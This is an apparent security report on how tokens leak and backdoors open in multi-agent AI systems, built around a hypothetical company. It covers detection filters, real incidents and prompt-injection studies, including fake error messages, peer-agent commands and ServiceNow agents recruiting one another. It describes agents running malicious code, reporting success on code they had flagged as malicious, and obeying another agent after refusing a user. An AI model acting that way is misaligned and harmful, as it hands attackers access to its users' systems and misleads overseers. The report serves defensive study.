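A filter that removes every sensitive value also removes the ones agents need. Ogundoyin and Ikram therefore designed RECONS, a filter that checks who will receive each value. It sits between the agents and processes each message or other output in three stages.

1. **Detect:** The filter looks for protected values with format rules, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a language model that judges meaning.
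2. **Decide:** It checks whether the policy allows this recipient to have this value. Only messages and reads from shared memory have an identifiable recipient, so for other channels the filter uses a general list of permitted fields.
3. **Transform:** It passes permitted values through and alters the rest. An account number becomes a different number in the same format, a name becomes a pseudonym, and a sentence about someone's health gets a vaguer wording. If none of these works, the filter deletes the value.

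The account numbers go through format-preserving encryption, which a program with the key can reverse. The same method would turn a token into a string that looks like a token but doesn't work.

The filter, not the agent's own model, decides what to block, because a model can recognise sensitive content and still leak it. In another study that Ogundoyin and Ikram summarise, models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

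The test covered 405 scenarios that were not used to develop the filter. Of the 34,884 occurrences of protected values in these scenarios, the filter should have blocked 34,581 and allowed 303. The first column of results below gives the share of the 34,581 that remained accessible to an unauthorised recipient, and the second gives the share of the 303 that still reached the authorised recipient.

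| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Authorised disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | reported as 0.0%, probably an error |
| Presidio, an open-source detector of personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

The 96.7% is far higher than the rates for the different arrangements because it is based on occurrences of values that needed blocking, while those rates are based on whole scenarios. The 0.0% makes little sense, since there was no filter to remove anything.

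RECONS blocked unauthorised disclosures about as well as blanket redaction and preserved far more of the authorised ones. But the 303 authorised occurrences come from only ten scenarios, so the 94.1% is a rough figure. Checking the recipient contributed less than the filter's design suggests. When Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced that check with a fixed list of permitted fields, unauthorised disclosure rose only from 29.25% to 29.81%, and all the authorised disclosures got through. In this test, most of the advantage over blanket redaction came from having a list of exceptions at all.

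On the scenarios used for development, the fixed list let 50 of 2,092 protected values through to added agents that shouldn't have had them, while the recipient check let none through. A stricter version of the recipient check also blocked a value if its authorised recipient could in principle forward it to someone unauthorised. That version blocked 14 of 17 legitimate disclosures, so the researchers dropped it.

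The filter's main weakness was detection. Of the 10,116 unauthorised disclosures that remained, 9,657 (95.5%) involved values that the filter had failed to detect. Nearly all the others occurred in channels without an identifiable recipient. Facts that depend on context, such as a legal strategy, were the hardest to catch, and 55.7% of them got through, compared with 23.3% of values with a recognisable format.

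### PRISM, a monitor for credentials

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a monitor that specifically targets tokens and passwords. It works while a model is still writing, before the text reaches the next agent.

Their starting point is a sequence of agents that add their output to one shared text. Suppose that an early agent brings in a secret and the later agents repeat it with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them repeats it is then

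1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If three later agents each independently have a 10% chance of repeating a secret, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. In practice the agents aren't independent, because each repetition gives the next agent another copy of the secret and may make further repetition more likely. Tapwal and colleagues report that leaks became more frequent as they extended the sequence from one agent to four.

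PRISM relies on a language model being less uncertain when it copies text than when it composes it. The model writes one word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Several fragments are plausible in ordinary prose, but when the model is partway through copying a key, almost all the probability falls on one, so the entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, drops.

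Low entropy alone isn't enough to identify a secret, since copying a standard licence text should lower entropy in much the same way. In the researchers' training data, normalised entropy averaged 0.094 for leaking outputs and 0.183 for clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both groups, so the two overlap heavily. PRISM therefore combines 16 signals, including entropy, whether the text looks like a key, and whether the agent has just used a tool. A simple statistical model turns them into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each fragment. PRISM passes fragments that score below 0.30, masks those from 0.30 to 0.60, and stops the output if a fragment scores higher.

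The test used 2,000 tasks, a simulated company repository with 40 secrets, and four small open models working in sequence as planner, researcher, coder and executor. The tasks covered 13 kinds of attack at three levels of pressure. Tapwal and colleagues trained the monitor on secrets from medical systems and tested it on secrets from a payment business, with no overlap between the two.

Without a defence, 71.2% of tasks leaked at least one secret into the final output. Even at the lowest pressure, where the requests were largely innocent, 70.4% did. PRISM reduced the leak rate to zero. The best alternative, a model trained to label secrets in finished text, left 15.0% of tasks leaking, and a written instruction to the agents left 49.3%. Two common secret scanners did poorly in their default settings, with 43.3% of tasks still leaking under detect-secrets and 64.2% under TruffleHog.

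Some of the other figures are inconsistent. Tapwal and colleagues give PRISM a recall of 0.712, which would normally mean it missed 28.8% of the leaks, yet they observed no leaks with PRISM. They probably divided by the wrong total. For eight of the nine defences, the stated recall equals the drop in the number of leaking tasks divided by all 2,000 tasks, including those that never leaked. Measured against the 1,424 tasks that leaked without a defence, PRISM's recall would be 100%.

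The claim that PRISM left 89.3% of outputs unchanged is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. If 71.2% of tasks leaked without PRISM and none did with it, it must have altered far more than 10.7% of the outputs. The study's scores also place 67.9% of outputs in the range where PRISM stops the text. PRISM may therefore have blocked a good deal of useful work to prevent leaks, but the study doesn't measure how many tasks the agents still completed.

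The scoring could also miss leaks. It counted a task as a leak only if the final output contained a secret verbatim, so a reversed or encoded key would have counted as safe. It also didn't count leaks between agents, although PRISM monitors each agent's output before the next agent receives it. PRISM might not catch a secret in a file that the harness forwards directly, because no model writes that text.

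PRISM's best version also needs the model's internal probabilities, which providers of hosted models don't always share. In a test on 200 tasks, a version that used only the visible text let 1.4% leak.

### How far the rates apply to tokens

Most of the protected values in the first two studies are personal or business information, which can leak in paraphrase. For example, a message that a patient is receiving treatment for diabetes reveals the diagnosis without quoting the record. A token, however, is usable only if every character is correct. When El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted detected leaks by type, 82% were paraphrases and 18% were marker strings or structured values. The 68.8% leak rate for messages is therefore probably higher than the rate for usable tokens. Taking 18% of it wouldn't give a sound estimate either, because the breakdown covers only 226 leaks and the vaults were not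 filled with tokens.

Agents also make copying errors. In their comparison of frameworks, Ogundoyin and Ikram checked names, phone numbers, account numbers and similar values, and found the correct value in 48.47% of cases overall. The rate was 87.15% in AutoGen and 26.40% in LangGraph. But PRISM's test required exact copies, and small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters produced them in most tasks. Models can therefore copy a key exactly, but every task in that test was aimed at secrets, so its leak rate doesn't show how often agents would leak them in ordinary work.

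Some models may also be more careful with identifiers than with other information. In the hierarchy, Gemini-3.7-Flash never passed a social security number, email address or account number to an added agent, but it passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal histories in 63.6%. It might be as careful with tokens, but an agent may need a token to finish its job, which is seldom true of a social security number. An agent that pastes in a whole settings file may also include a token without singling it out. None of the three studies measured how often working tokens pass between agents during ordinary tasks.

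Tokens should be easier to filter than most business data. A rule for a known format, such as a key's prefix, can be very effective. When Ogundoyin and Ikram added one for local phone numbers, detection rose from 19.6% to 99.3%. A company can also search for its own tokens without storing them in readable form. PRISM includes such a check, which compares hashes (one-way fingerprints) of eight-character stretches of text with those of registered secrets. The check found nothing further in the test because the monitor had already stopped every leak. It could still be useful as a simple filter between agents, though it would miss unregistered tokens.

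Deciding who may receive a token is simpler too. Agents rarely need one another's tokens, especially if a credential broker makes the calls for them, so Larkfield could remove every token from every message and lose little. Blanket redaction does more harm when agents need names and dates to do their work. In the RECONS test, it removed about four-fifths of the authorised disclosures.

Detection would still have to cover shared memory and tool calls as well as messages. Before tuning, RECONS recognised 85.3% of fixed-format values in messages between agents, but only 40.5% in writes to shared memory and 39.2% in the arguments of tool calls. Memory writes and tool arguments are structured fields, where a value often appears without the surrounding words that help identify it.

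Even a filter that caught 85.3% of tokens would do poorly against a token that appears repeatedly. If misses were independent, a token sent in five messages would get through at least once in about 55% of cases. In practice, a filter that recognises a token once will probably recognise it again, and one that misses it may miss every copy. Removing four copies out of five gives little protection, because the receiving agent needs only one copy to use the token.

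## What a copied token lets its holder do in connected systems

Larkfield's coding agent has posted its notes, with the cloud hosting key in them, on a public bug report. The stranger who copies the key doesn't need to find a flaw in the hosting service, because the service accepts the key from anyone. Kenney and colleagues call the stages that follow execution and persistence. In more detail, they might run like this:

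1. The stranger tests whether the key is live by sending a harmless request, such as one for the name of the account. An error suggests that the key has expired or that Larkfield has revoked it.
2. The stranger uses the key within its scope. This key permits copying disks, so they copy the disk of a server.
3. They search the copy for more secrets and find the production database token in a settings file.
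4. They use that token to move to the database, where they start again with a test.
5. They may also create a new key in the hosting account, which keeps working after Larkfield deletes the old one.

The stranger has now reached two systems with a key meant for one, and will reach a third if the disk also contains the monitoring service's token.

### Scope and the search for more secrets

A token's scope determines how much harm its holder can do without obtaining another. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who took over two service principals, the identities that applications use to log in to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The intruder used one to make more than 300 successful look-ups over about 15.5 hours, and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes.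 The main series of deletions took about seven minutes and removed most of the targeted storage accounts.

The victim had given the second service principal roles that let it manage storage accounts and databases, so Azure treated the deletions as authorised. Locks on some resources prevented part of the damage. The databases survived by luck, because the intruder's requests used a version of the interface that Azure didn't support. One service principal's secret had appeared in a public GitHub issue, much like Larkfield's key, though Microsoft couldn't confirm that the intruder found it there.

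The intruder also retrieved access keys for storage accounts, the third step in the list above. Many systems contain secrets that don't belong there. Microsoft reports finding more than 40,000 exposed credentials across 2,500 tenants (customers' separate areas in its cloud) by searching identity directories, which list a company's users and applications. Someone with a token that can only read such a directory may therefore find others there that can write or delete.

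An intruder can combine several of these moves. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes a case from the security company Barracuda that began with one unused cloud key. The intruder moved through various systems and tokens and had compromised about ten cloud accounts before anyone noticed 44 hours later.

### How long a copy stays useful

Suppose Larkfield's sales agent saves a complete OAuth response in the shared folder at 9:00. The response contains an access token valid for one hour and a refresh token valid for 90 days. Someone who copies only the access token at 9:40 can use it for 20 minutes. Someone who copies the refresh token can use it to get new access tokens for up to 90 days, unless Larkfield learns of the copy and revokes the token.

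Some authorization servers issue a new refresh token at every renewal and invalidate the old one, a practice that PromptQL's *How to Automate API Authentication for AI Agents* (2026) recommends. The stolen copy then stops working if the sales agent renews first. If the thief renews first, the agent's next attempt fails, which gives Larkfield a chance to notice the theft. A strict server treats reuse of an old refresh token as a sign of theft and cancels the whole grant.

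Applications can also log in with a client secret, which is in effect a password for the application. Its holder can exchange it for new access tokens, as with a refresh token, but no user has to log in first. It often remains valid for months or years.

A stolen signing key is even worse, because the thief can forge tokens without going through the authorization server. Connected systems often check signatures without contacting the issuer. Zuplo's *Authenticate an MCP server with Microsoft Entra ID (Azure AD) managed identity*, for example, describes a server that checks them using only stored copies of the issuer's public keys. The issuer would have no record of a forged token and couldn't revoke it individually. It would have to replace the signing key, and every system that trusted the old key would have to stop.

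### Why logs show the original owner

A connected system usually takes the caller's identity from the token and writes it in the log. Larkfield's hosting log will therefore show that the company's own account copied a disk, whether an engineer, an agent or the stranger sent the request.

Alarms can miss the theft of a token. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cites Microsoft's documentation, which warns that someone with an application's secret can blend in with its normal activity. Guessing passwords is much more conspicuous than using a valid secret, which works the first time. In one attack on Microsoft 365, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 caused more than 151,000 failed logins, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

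An investigator therefore has to look at other details, such as the network address and the pace of the requests. Storm-0940 used ARTEX, an open-source framework for security testing. Its AI agents plan and carry out attacks to reach a goal the operator sets. Microsoft found that ARTEX's rapid bursts of varied requests stand out in logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that such tools are currently easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be built to be less noticeable.

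These clues are weaker when one of a company's own agents uses another's token. If Larkfield's support agent calls the production database with the deployment agent's token, and both agents run on the same server, the call comes from the expected network address. Working fast in the middle of the night is also normal for both agents. Larkfield would need the harness's record of which agent made the call.

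### Token passthrough

An intermediate server can blur the identity of the caller even when nobody has stolen anything. Suppose that Larkfield's sales agent reaches the sales database through an MCP server. In token passthrough, the MCP server accepts a token from the agent without checking that the token was meant for it, and forwards the same token to the database. This is convenient for the developer, who doesn't have to arrange a second login, but it causes several problems:

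- The database can't tell from the token whether the agent or the MCP server made the request, so its log is of little use after an incident.
- The agent holds a token that works at the database directly. It can go around any limits that the MCP server sets, such as a maximum of 100 customer records per request.
- Anyone who takes over the MCP server can collect the tokens that pass through it and use them at the database.
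- A thief with a database token from somewhere else can send it through the MCP server, and the requests will appear to come from a trusted program.

The 2025 editions of the MCP specification forbid token passthrough. They require a server to accept only tokens issued for it and to use a separate token when it calls another service, such as a database. The agent's token then doesn't work at the database, and the database can record the MCP server as the caller. But the server still acts with its own authority, so it can become a confused deputy, using that authority for a caller that lacks it.

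Zuplo cites the 28 July 2026 version of the specification. In its setup, the MCP server compares the token's audience with its own identifier, which stops someone from using a token issued for a different Azure service. But Zuplo notes that the specification's OAuth procedure is optional. More than half of the open-source MCP servers in the analysis cited earlier relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, which often have no audience to check.

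### The theft of Drift's tokens, August 2025

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. An intruder stole these tokens in 2025.

The timeline below combines the statements in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* with Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

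| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder gets into Salesloft's GitHub account, downloads code, adds a guest user and explores the company's systems |
| Date not given | The intruder enters Drift's Amazon cloud environment and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
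| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google confirms that the theft goes beyond Salesforce and reports that it has revoked the tokens for Drift's email connection |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though this is not a count of confirmed thefts. In its statements, Salesloft said only that it had notified all affected customers. A single theft still gave the intruder access to many companies, because Drift kept their tokens together.

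The intruder first counted the records in several categories, such as accounts, users and support cases, and then exported large volumes of them. Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted to collect more credentials. They observed the intruder searching the stolen data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service for storing and analysing data. Support cases can contain such secrets because customers sometimes paste a password or key when they report a problem. Neither Google nor Salesloft reports how many working secrets the intruder found this way.

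At the start of the attack, the intruder had also used personal access tokens to explore Salesloft's GitHub account and look for secrets, according to Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the case for Salesloft. The intruder took code and secrets from environment variables, which are settings programs read when they start. When Salesloft published its findings in September, CyberScoop pointed out that the company hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or from there into the Amazon environment.

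In Salesforce's logs, the intruder's requests appeared under the user account that Drift normally used. Google advised customers to look for unusual activity by that account. Salesloft gave them a more practical test by listing the network addresses that Drift used. A successful login with a Drift token from any other address was suspect. The intruder deleted some of the query jobs, but the logs remained.

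The revocation on 20 August came 12 days after the first known export and two days after the last. It stopped further use of the Salesforce tokens but could not recover the exported data. The email tokens stayed valid longer because the first response covered only the Salesforce connection. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but it had to ask customers to revoke the API keys they managed themselves.

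The intruder took the tokens from the cloud environment behind Drift. Neither company reports that the intruder manipulated Drift's language model or that agents passed tokens to one another. The case is still relevant to a company like Larkfield because a stolen token works the same way whether it came from a database or a conversation. It also shows the danger of storing many agents' tokens in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite a similar incident from June 2024, when the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets on its hosting service and advised users to replace them.

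### Five minutes from a search to a key vault

The Drift intruder was active for months. In November 2026, Microsoft disclosed a much faster intrusion carried out by an AI agent. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for applications' client secrets. Agents then used those secrets to act inside the companies that owned the applications.

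Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article on GitGuardian's research, describes the fastest case. An AI agent searched public GitHub, found a client secret and logged in as the application it belonged to. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent began to take data from Azure Key Vault, where companies using Azure store their secrets. A batch of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one.

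The article states that the agent needed no human help with this correction. Infobae, more cautiously, writes that Microsoft presents such sequences as indications of how the agents behaved. It also stresses that the five minutes come from one observed case and are not an average. They are counted from the start of the search, so they don't show how long the secret had already been public.

A vault keeps secrets out of code and chats, but some application has to be able to read it. If that application's client secret leaks, the thief can get every other secret the application has permission to read. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers in one ARTEX campaign also stole storage keys and API keys for AI services. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in a separate ARTEX campaign, which Amazon observed,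 attackers used stolen keys for AI models to fund their search for more credentials.

GitGuardian researchers tested the search stage by planting nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository. They put some in settings files and others in old versions of the code or on side branches, which are parallel versions that developers work on separately. They gave the repository to an ARTEX agent that had no special tool for finding secrets. In some prompts they asked the agent to look for exposed secrets, and in others they asked it only to assess the repository's security.

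The agent found eight of the nine secrets in every run where it investigated. It began looking for them within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned secrets. One that it found was an Amazon key that the researchers had added in one commit and removed in the next. Deleting a secret from the current version of the code therefore gives little protection against an agent that reads the commit history.

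The result covers "every run in which it investigated", which excludes any runs in which the agent did not investigate. The article does not give the number of runs or explain why the agent missed the ninth credential. A repository with nine planted secrets is also easier to search than all of GitHub. The test covers only the discovery of credentials, because the model refused to use them. Microsoft's case covers the later steps, but the attackers in that case may have used a different model or removed the model's safeguards.

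### What this speed does to manual revocation

To revoke a token by hand, someone at Larkfield has to notice the leak, find out which programs use the token, install a replacement in each of them and cancel the old one. This can easily take a day. Moltbook's maintainer was quicker, but the first repair still came 101 minutes after the first message, about 20 times as long as the agent took to reach the key vault.

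A person who starts responding only when the misuse begins will therefore be too late to stop a theft like the one Microsoft described. A short access token lifetime, such as an hour, wouldn't have stopped it either, because the whole sequence took five minutes. It also wouldn't have kept the thief out afterwards, because they could exchange the client secret for new access tokens until the secret expired or its owner revoked it.

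Manual revocation can still limit the damage in slower intrusions. The exports from Salesforce lasted 11 days, and the intruder in the Azure deletion case spent more than 15 hours looking around with one of the service principals. Revocation within an hour would have cut both short if someone had noticed them in time. Storm-0940's password attack left less time to revoke access, because the group got privileged access in less than three hours. Owners who find a leak before any attacker does may have days to replace the secret.

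A fast intrusion also gives the owner more to revoke. An agent that has read a vault may have dozens of secrets, and revoking one leaves the rest working. The intruder may have created new secrets too. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* discusses an example from October 2026. Storm-0940 had compromised application identities connected to the backup service of ConnectWise, a software supplier, and used them to attempt logins to more than 2,250 customers' tenants. Most of these are not confirmed breaches, but Microsoft found new credentials and changed permissions in some tenants. ConnectWise could disable its own connections, but it couldn't determine what had changed in every customer's tenant, so the customers had to check for themselves.

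Companies sometimes fix a security flaw but leave the stolen credentials valid. On 18 November 2026, Microsoft found a flaw in an Azure service for managing APIs, and it fixed the flaw the next day. iTnews' *Have I Been Pwned pwned by exploited Azure flaw?* reports that Microsoft warned the fix did not cancel credentials attackers had already taken. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has appeared in a breach, couldn't rule out that its subscribers' API keys were among those stolen. It let subscribers decide whether to replace their keys, because a forced change would have broken their programs.

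Attackers can reuse stolen secrets that haven't been replaced. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that attackers used stolen Microsoft secrets in May 2026 to publish malicious software packages. Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and the same group seems to have used them again to compromise 73 of the company's repositories.

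GitGuardian recommends automating revocation, which is the only way to respond within minutes. But an automatic system will sometimes revoke a token because of a false alarm. If Larkfield's system revokes the payroll token on payday, the staff don't get paid until someone issues a new one. Larkfield would risk less by giving each program its own narrowly scoped token, because a mistaken revocation would then stop only that program.

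## How code and instructions from another agent can open a backdoor

An agent can open a backdoor, a lasting way around a system's normal access checks, by running code or following instructions from another agent. The backdoor can be a program that an intruder has left on a server. Revoking a stolen token shuts out everyone who holds a copy of it, but it doesn't remove the program, which may be able to read the replacement token as soon as someone installs it.

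Suppose that a stranger wants to get into Larkfield's cloud hosting account and has no token for it.

1. A file arrives. The stranger files a public bug report and attaches a small project that supposedly reproduces the fault. The coding agent saves the project in the common folder.
2. The receiving agent trusts it. The coding agent has no server to test the project on, so it asks the deployment agent to run it. The request comes from another Larkfield agent and looks like ordinary work.
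3. The code runs with the receiver's tokens. The project's set-up script starts under the deployment agent's account and uses its hosting token.
4. Something stays behind. The script creates a second key for the hosting account and sends it to the stranger.

Only the fourth step makes this a backdoor. If the script had only copied a disk, Larkfield would have lost data, but the stranger would have had to start again to get back in. The two agents never exchange a token, so a filter for secrets in their messages would find nothing to remove.

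### Files that coding agents trust

The file in the first step can be an attachment, a repository, a skill, a software package or a configuration file. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026), an article Google published in May, sorts the files that coding agents trust into four groups.

| Group | What the file does | Google's example |
|---|---|---|
| Executes | starts commands when someone opens a project, launches a debugger or rebuilds an environment | a task file in a fake coding challenge, which fetched code from GitHub and ran it |
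| Instructs | tells the agent how to behave in a project | a skill file that told the agent to send out API keys as "maintenance" and not to mention it to the user |
| Connects | sets the tools, permissions and outside services that the agent uses | two settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to other companies' servers instead of Anthropic's |
| Extends | adds other people's code to an editor or browser | an editor extension that contained a known political protest program |

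Most of these files are valid text in the expected format, so scanners that look for known malicious code tend to miss them. VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, first received the task file on 19 March, and no scanner flagged it for several days. The skill file went undetected for almost two months.

The settings files are perhaps the most worrying of the four for a company like Larkfield, because the agent seems to work normally while another company's server receives its prompts, source code and any tokens in them. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra add that the server could plausibly also send instructions back to the agent, though they don't report seeing this. If Larkfield's coding agent saves one of these files in a shared repository, the file may also redirect the traffic of any other agent that works there later, even if the two agents never exchange messages.

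In this article, Google is advertising the AI-based analysis tool that flagged the examples, and it doesn't say how often the tool raises false alarms. Google also acknowledges that although risky skill files have increased since the start of 2026, not all of them were necessarily harmful.

### Malicious skills in the OpenClaw marketplace

Skills are an obvious way to deliver a malicious file, since they combine instructions with code. OpenClaw's users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing one there required only a text file of instructions and an account more than a week old.

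In its first audit, the security company Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, and 335 of them apparently belonged to a single campaign. The attackers disguised these as cryptocurrency wallets, video tools, software updaters and connections to Google Workspace. They wrote in the instructions that the skill needed another program to work, and that program stole passwords and keys. By 16 February 2026, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

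Other counts from the same weeks differ. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites an analysis by the security group Antiy CERT that attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, including 677 to one account. The security company Bitdefender classed about 17% of the skills it analysed as malicious. These figures cover different dates and samples, so they can't be combined into one trend.

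Most of the attacks used the same method. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection for testing scanners, includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite. It describes most of the sample as ordinary supply-chain malware (malicious code in software that other people install) transferred to skills. A few skills were better hidden. Koi found two working tools for a betting market with a single malicious line among hundreds of ordinary ones. That line ran whenever someone searched for a market, so a reviewer who checked only the installation would have missed it.

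OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub automatically approves harmless skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, called this "one layer" of defence.

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that the marketplace hadn't blocked:

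- Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite as the February campaign. One of them had passed the automatic audit.
- One had 22 megabytes of padding after its malicious command, which made the file too large for many scanners to process.
- One gave financial advice with links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of links from the publisher's server at every use, so the publisher could change the advice after installation.
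- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, as part of a scheme to drive up the price of a new coin.

OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many others got through.

Scanners also give conflicting results. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of them on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 (38%). The comparison doesn't show which scanner was right, but a company that relies on one would often get a different result from another. Users' reviews are little help, since about 78% of skills had no stars and no comments. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026), based on 35,878 skills, covers publishers who conceal instructions from the people checking them.

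A skill may become malicious after someone reviews it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports research by the security company Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims could be much smaller, because a download doesn't show that anyone ran the malicious version.

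### How a false error message got agents to run code

A file from outside has to reach an agent that can run it. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this in the AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT frameworks. In a typical set-up, one agent read files and web pages, another ran code, and a coordinator chose which agent acted next. An innocent user asked the system to show the contents of a file or page that an attacker had written.

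The text was a fake error message stating that the system could open the file only by running it as a program. The reading agent returned this message as its result. The coordinator, which is supposed to find a way around errors, then told the code agent to run the file. The program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer, but the researchers had altered the code agent to record the attempt instead of running the program.

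They tested four models, with three versions of the error message and two wordings of the user's request, ten times each. The table shows how often the system tried to run the program when the attack came from a web page.

| Framework and coordination | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, coordinator with a task list | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
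| AutoGen, coordinator without a task list | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, default | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues summarise these results as average success rates of 45–64%, but some of the averages can't be right. For AutoGen with a fixed order, they give an average of 58%, which is lower than all four rates in that row, so the rates for individual models are a better guide.

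GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user directly asked it to, and it refused outright in 72% of those tests. But it ran the web page's code in 58–90% of runs, depending on the framework. Three older prompt-injection texts almost never worked in these systems. For that reason, and because their attack targets the coordination between agents, Triedman and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection. It is still prompt injection in the broader sense, and it turns the reading agent into a confused deputy.

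A refusal by one agent didn't always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent declined to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some itself, with a comment that nobody should execute it, and the code agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted that the code was malicious but reported success to the coordinator, which told it to go ahead. Another system finished its task on a harmless file, then looked through the rest of the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

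The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered. When the malicious code was on the same page as the false error, the attack's average success rate against AutoGen dropped to about 20%. When the page was presented as a screenshot instead of readable text, the attack worked in 27–36% of runs. The four models date from 2024, so these rates should not be applied to current models. The weakness comes partly from the coordinator's job, since a coordinator that ignored every error report would be of little use.

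### Requests from a peer agent

Triedman and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the sender. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to isolate it in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) by giving 18 models the same malicious command in three ways. The command installed a program that gave the researchers remote control of a test computer.

In the first test, the user's prompt contained the command. In the second, the researchers hid it as white text in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an ordinary question. The paper calls this a "RAG backdoor", although hidden text can deliver an attack without leaving anything lasting behind. In the third test, the agent that read the document couldn't run commands, but it had information about a second agent that could.

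| Source of the command | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

The users noticed nothing in the last two tests, because the agents also answered their questions correctly. Five models ran the command from the user's prompt even though they had recognised it as malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat having a tool as permission to use it.

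These percentages are the share of models on which an attack succeeded at least once in up to 18 runs (six versions, each tried up to three times), not the share of attempts that succeeded. The peer attack was still reliable, since its most effective version worked on every model. The most effective version of the document attack worked in 77.8% of cases.

Only three of the 18 models support the finding that models obey another agent after refusing a user or a document. Llama 4 resisted both the user's prompt and the document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document. All three ran the command when another agent passed it on.

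Trust in a peer may not be the whole explanation. The user's prompt and the document pressured the agent to run the command, for example by demanding that it act immediately without asking for confirmation. The reading agent forwarded only the bare command, which gave the second agent less reason for suspicion. The second agent's only job was also to execute whatever the first one sent. Lupinacci and colleagues write that they isolated trust between agents as the only factor, but that would have required testing the same executing agent with the same bare command from a human. The practical risk is much the same either way, because real systems often include an agent, such as Larkfield's deployment agent, whose job is to carry out other agents' requests.

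### ServiceNow agents that recruit one another

Researchers built the systems in both experiments specifically for testing. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described a similar weakness in a commercial product. ServiceNow sells software for help desks and other office work, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and divide up a task. Three default settings made this possible: the underlying model supported discovery, newly published agents were visible to others, and agents on the same chat channel belonged to the same team.

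Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested it with an account that could create help-desk tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

1. He created a ticket with a hidden instruction in its description. It asked for the text of another, confidential ticket and suggested finding a different agent if necessary.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. This agent could read tickets but not change them.
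3. The agent recruited a second one, which could read and change records.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text into the ticket that Costello's account owned, where he could read it.

The second agent had this access because Now Assist agents normally use the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. The person who plants the text doesn't need any permissions. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

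Copying the text was theft, but it left no way back in. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an ordinary user the administrator role. This is a backdoor because the user would keep the role after the conversation ended.

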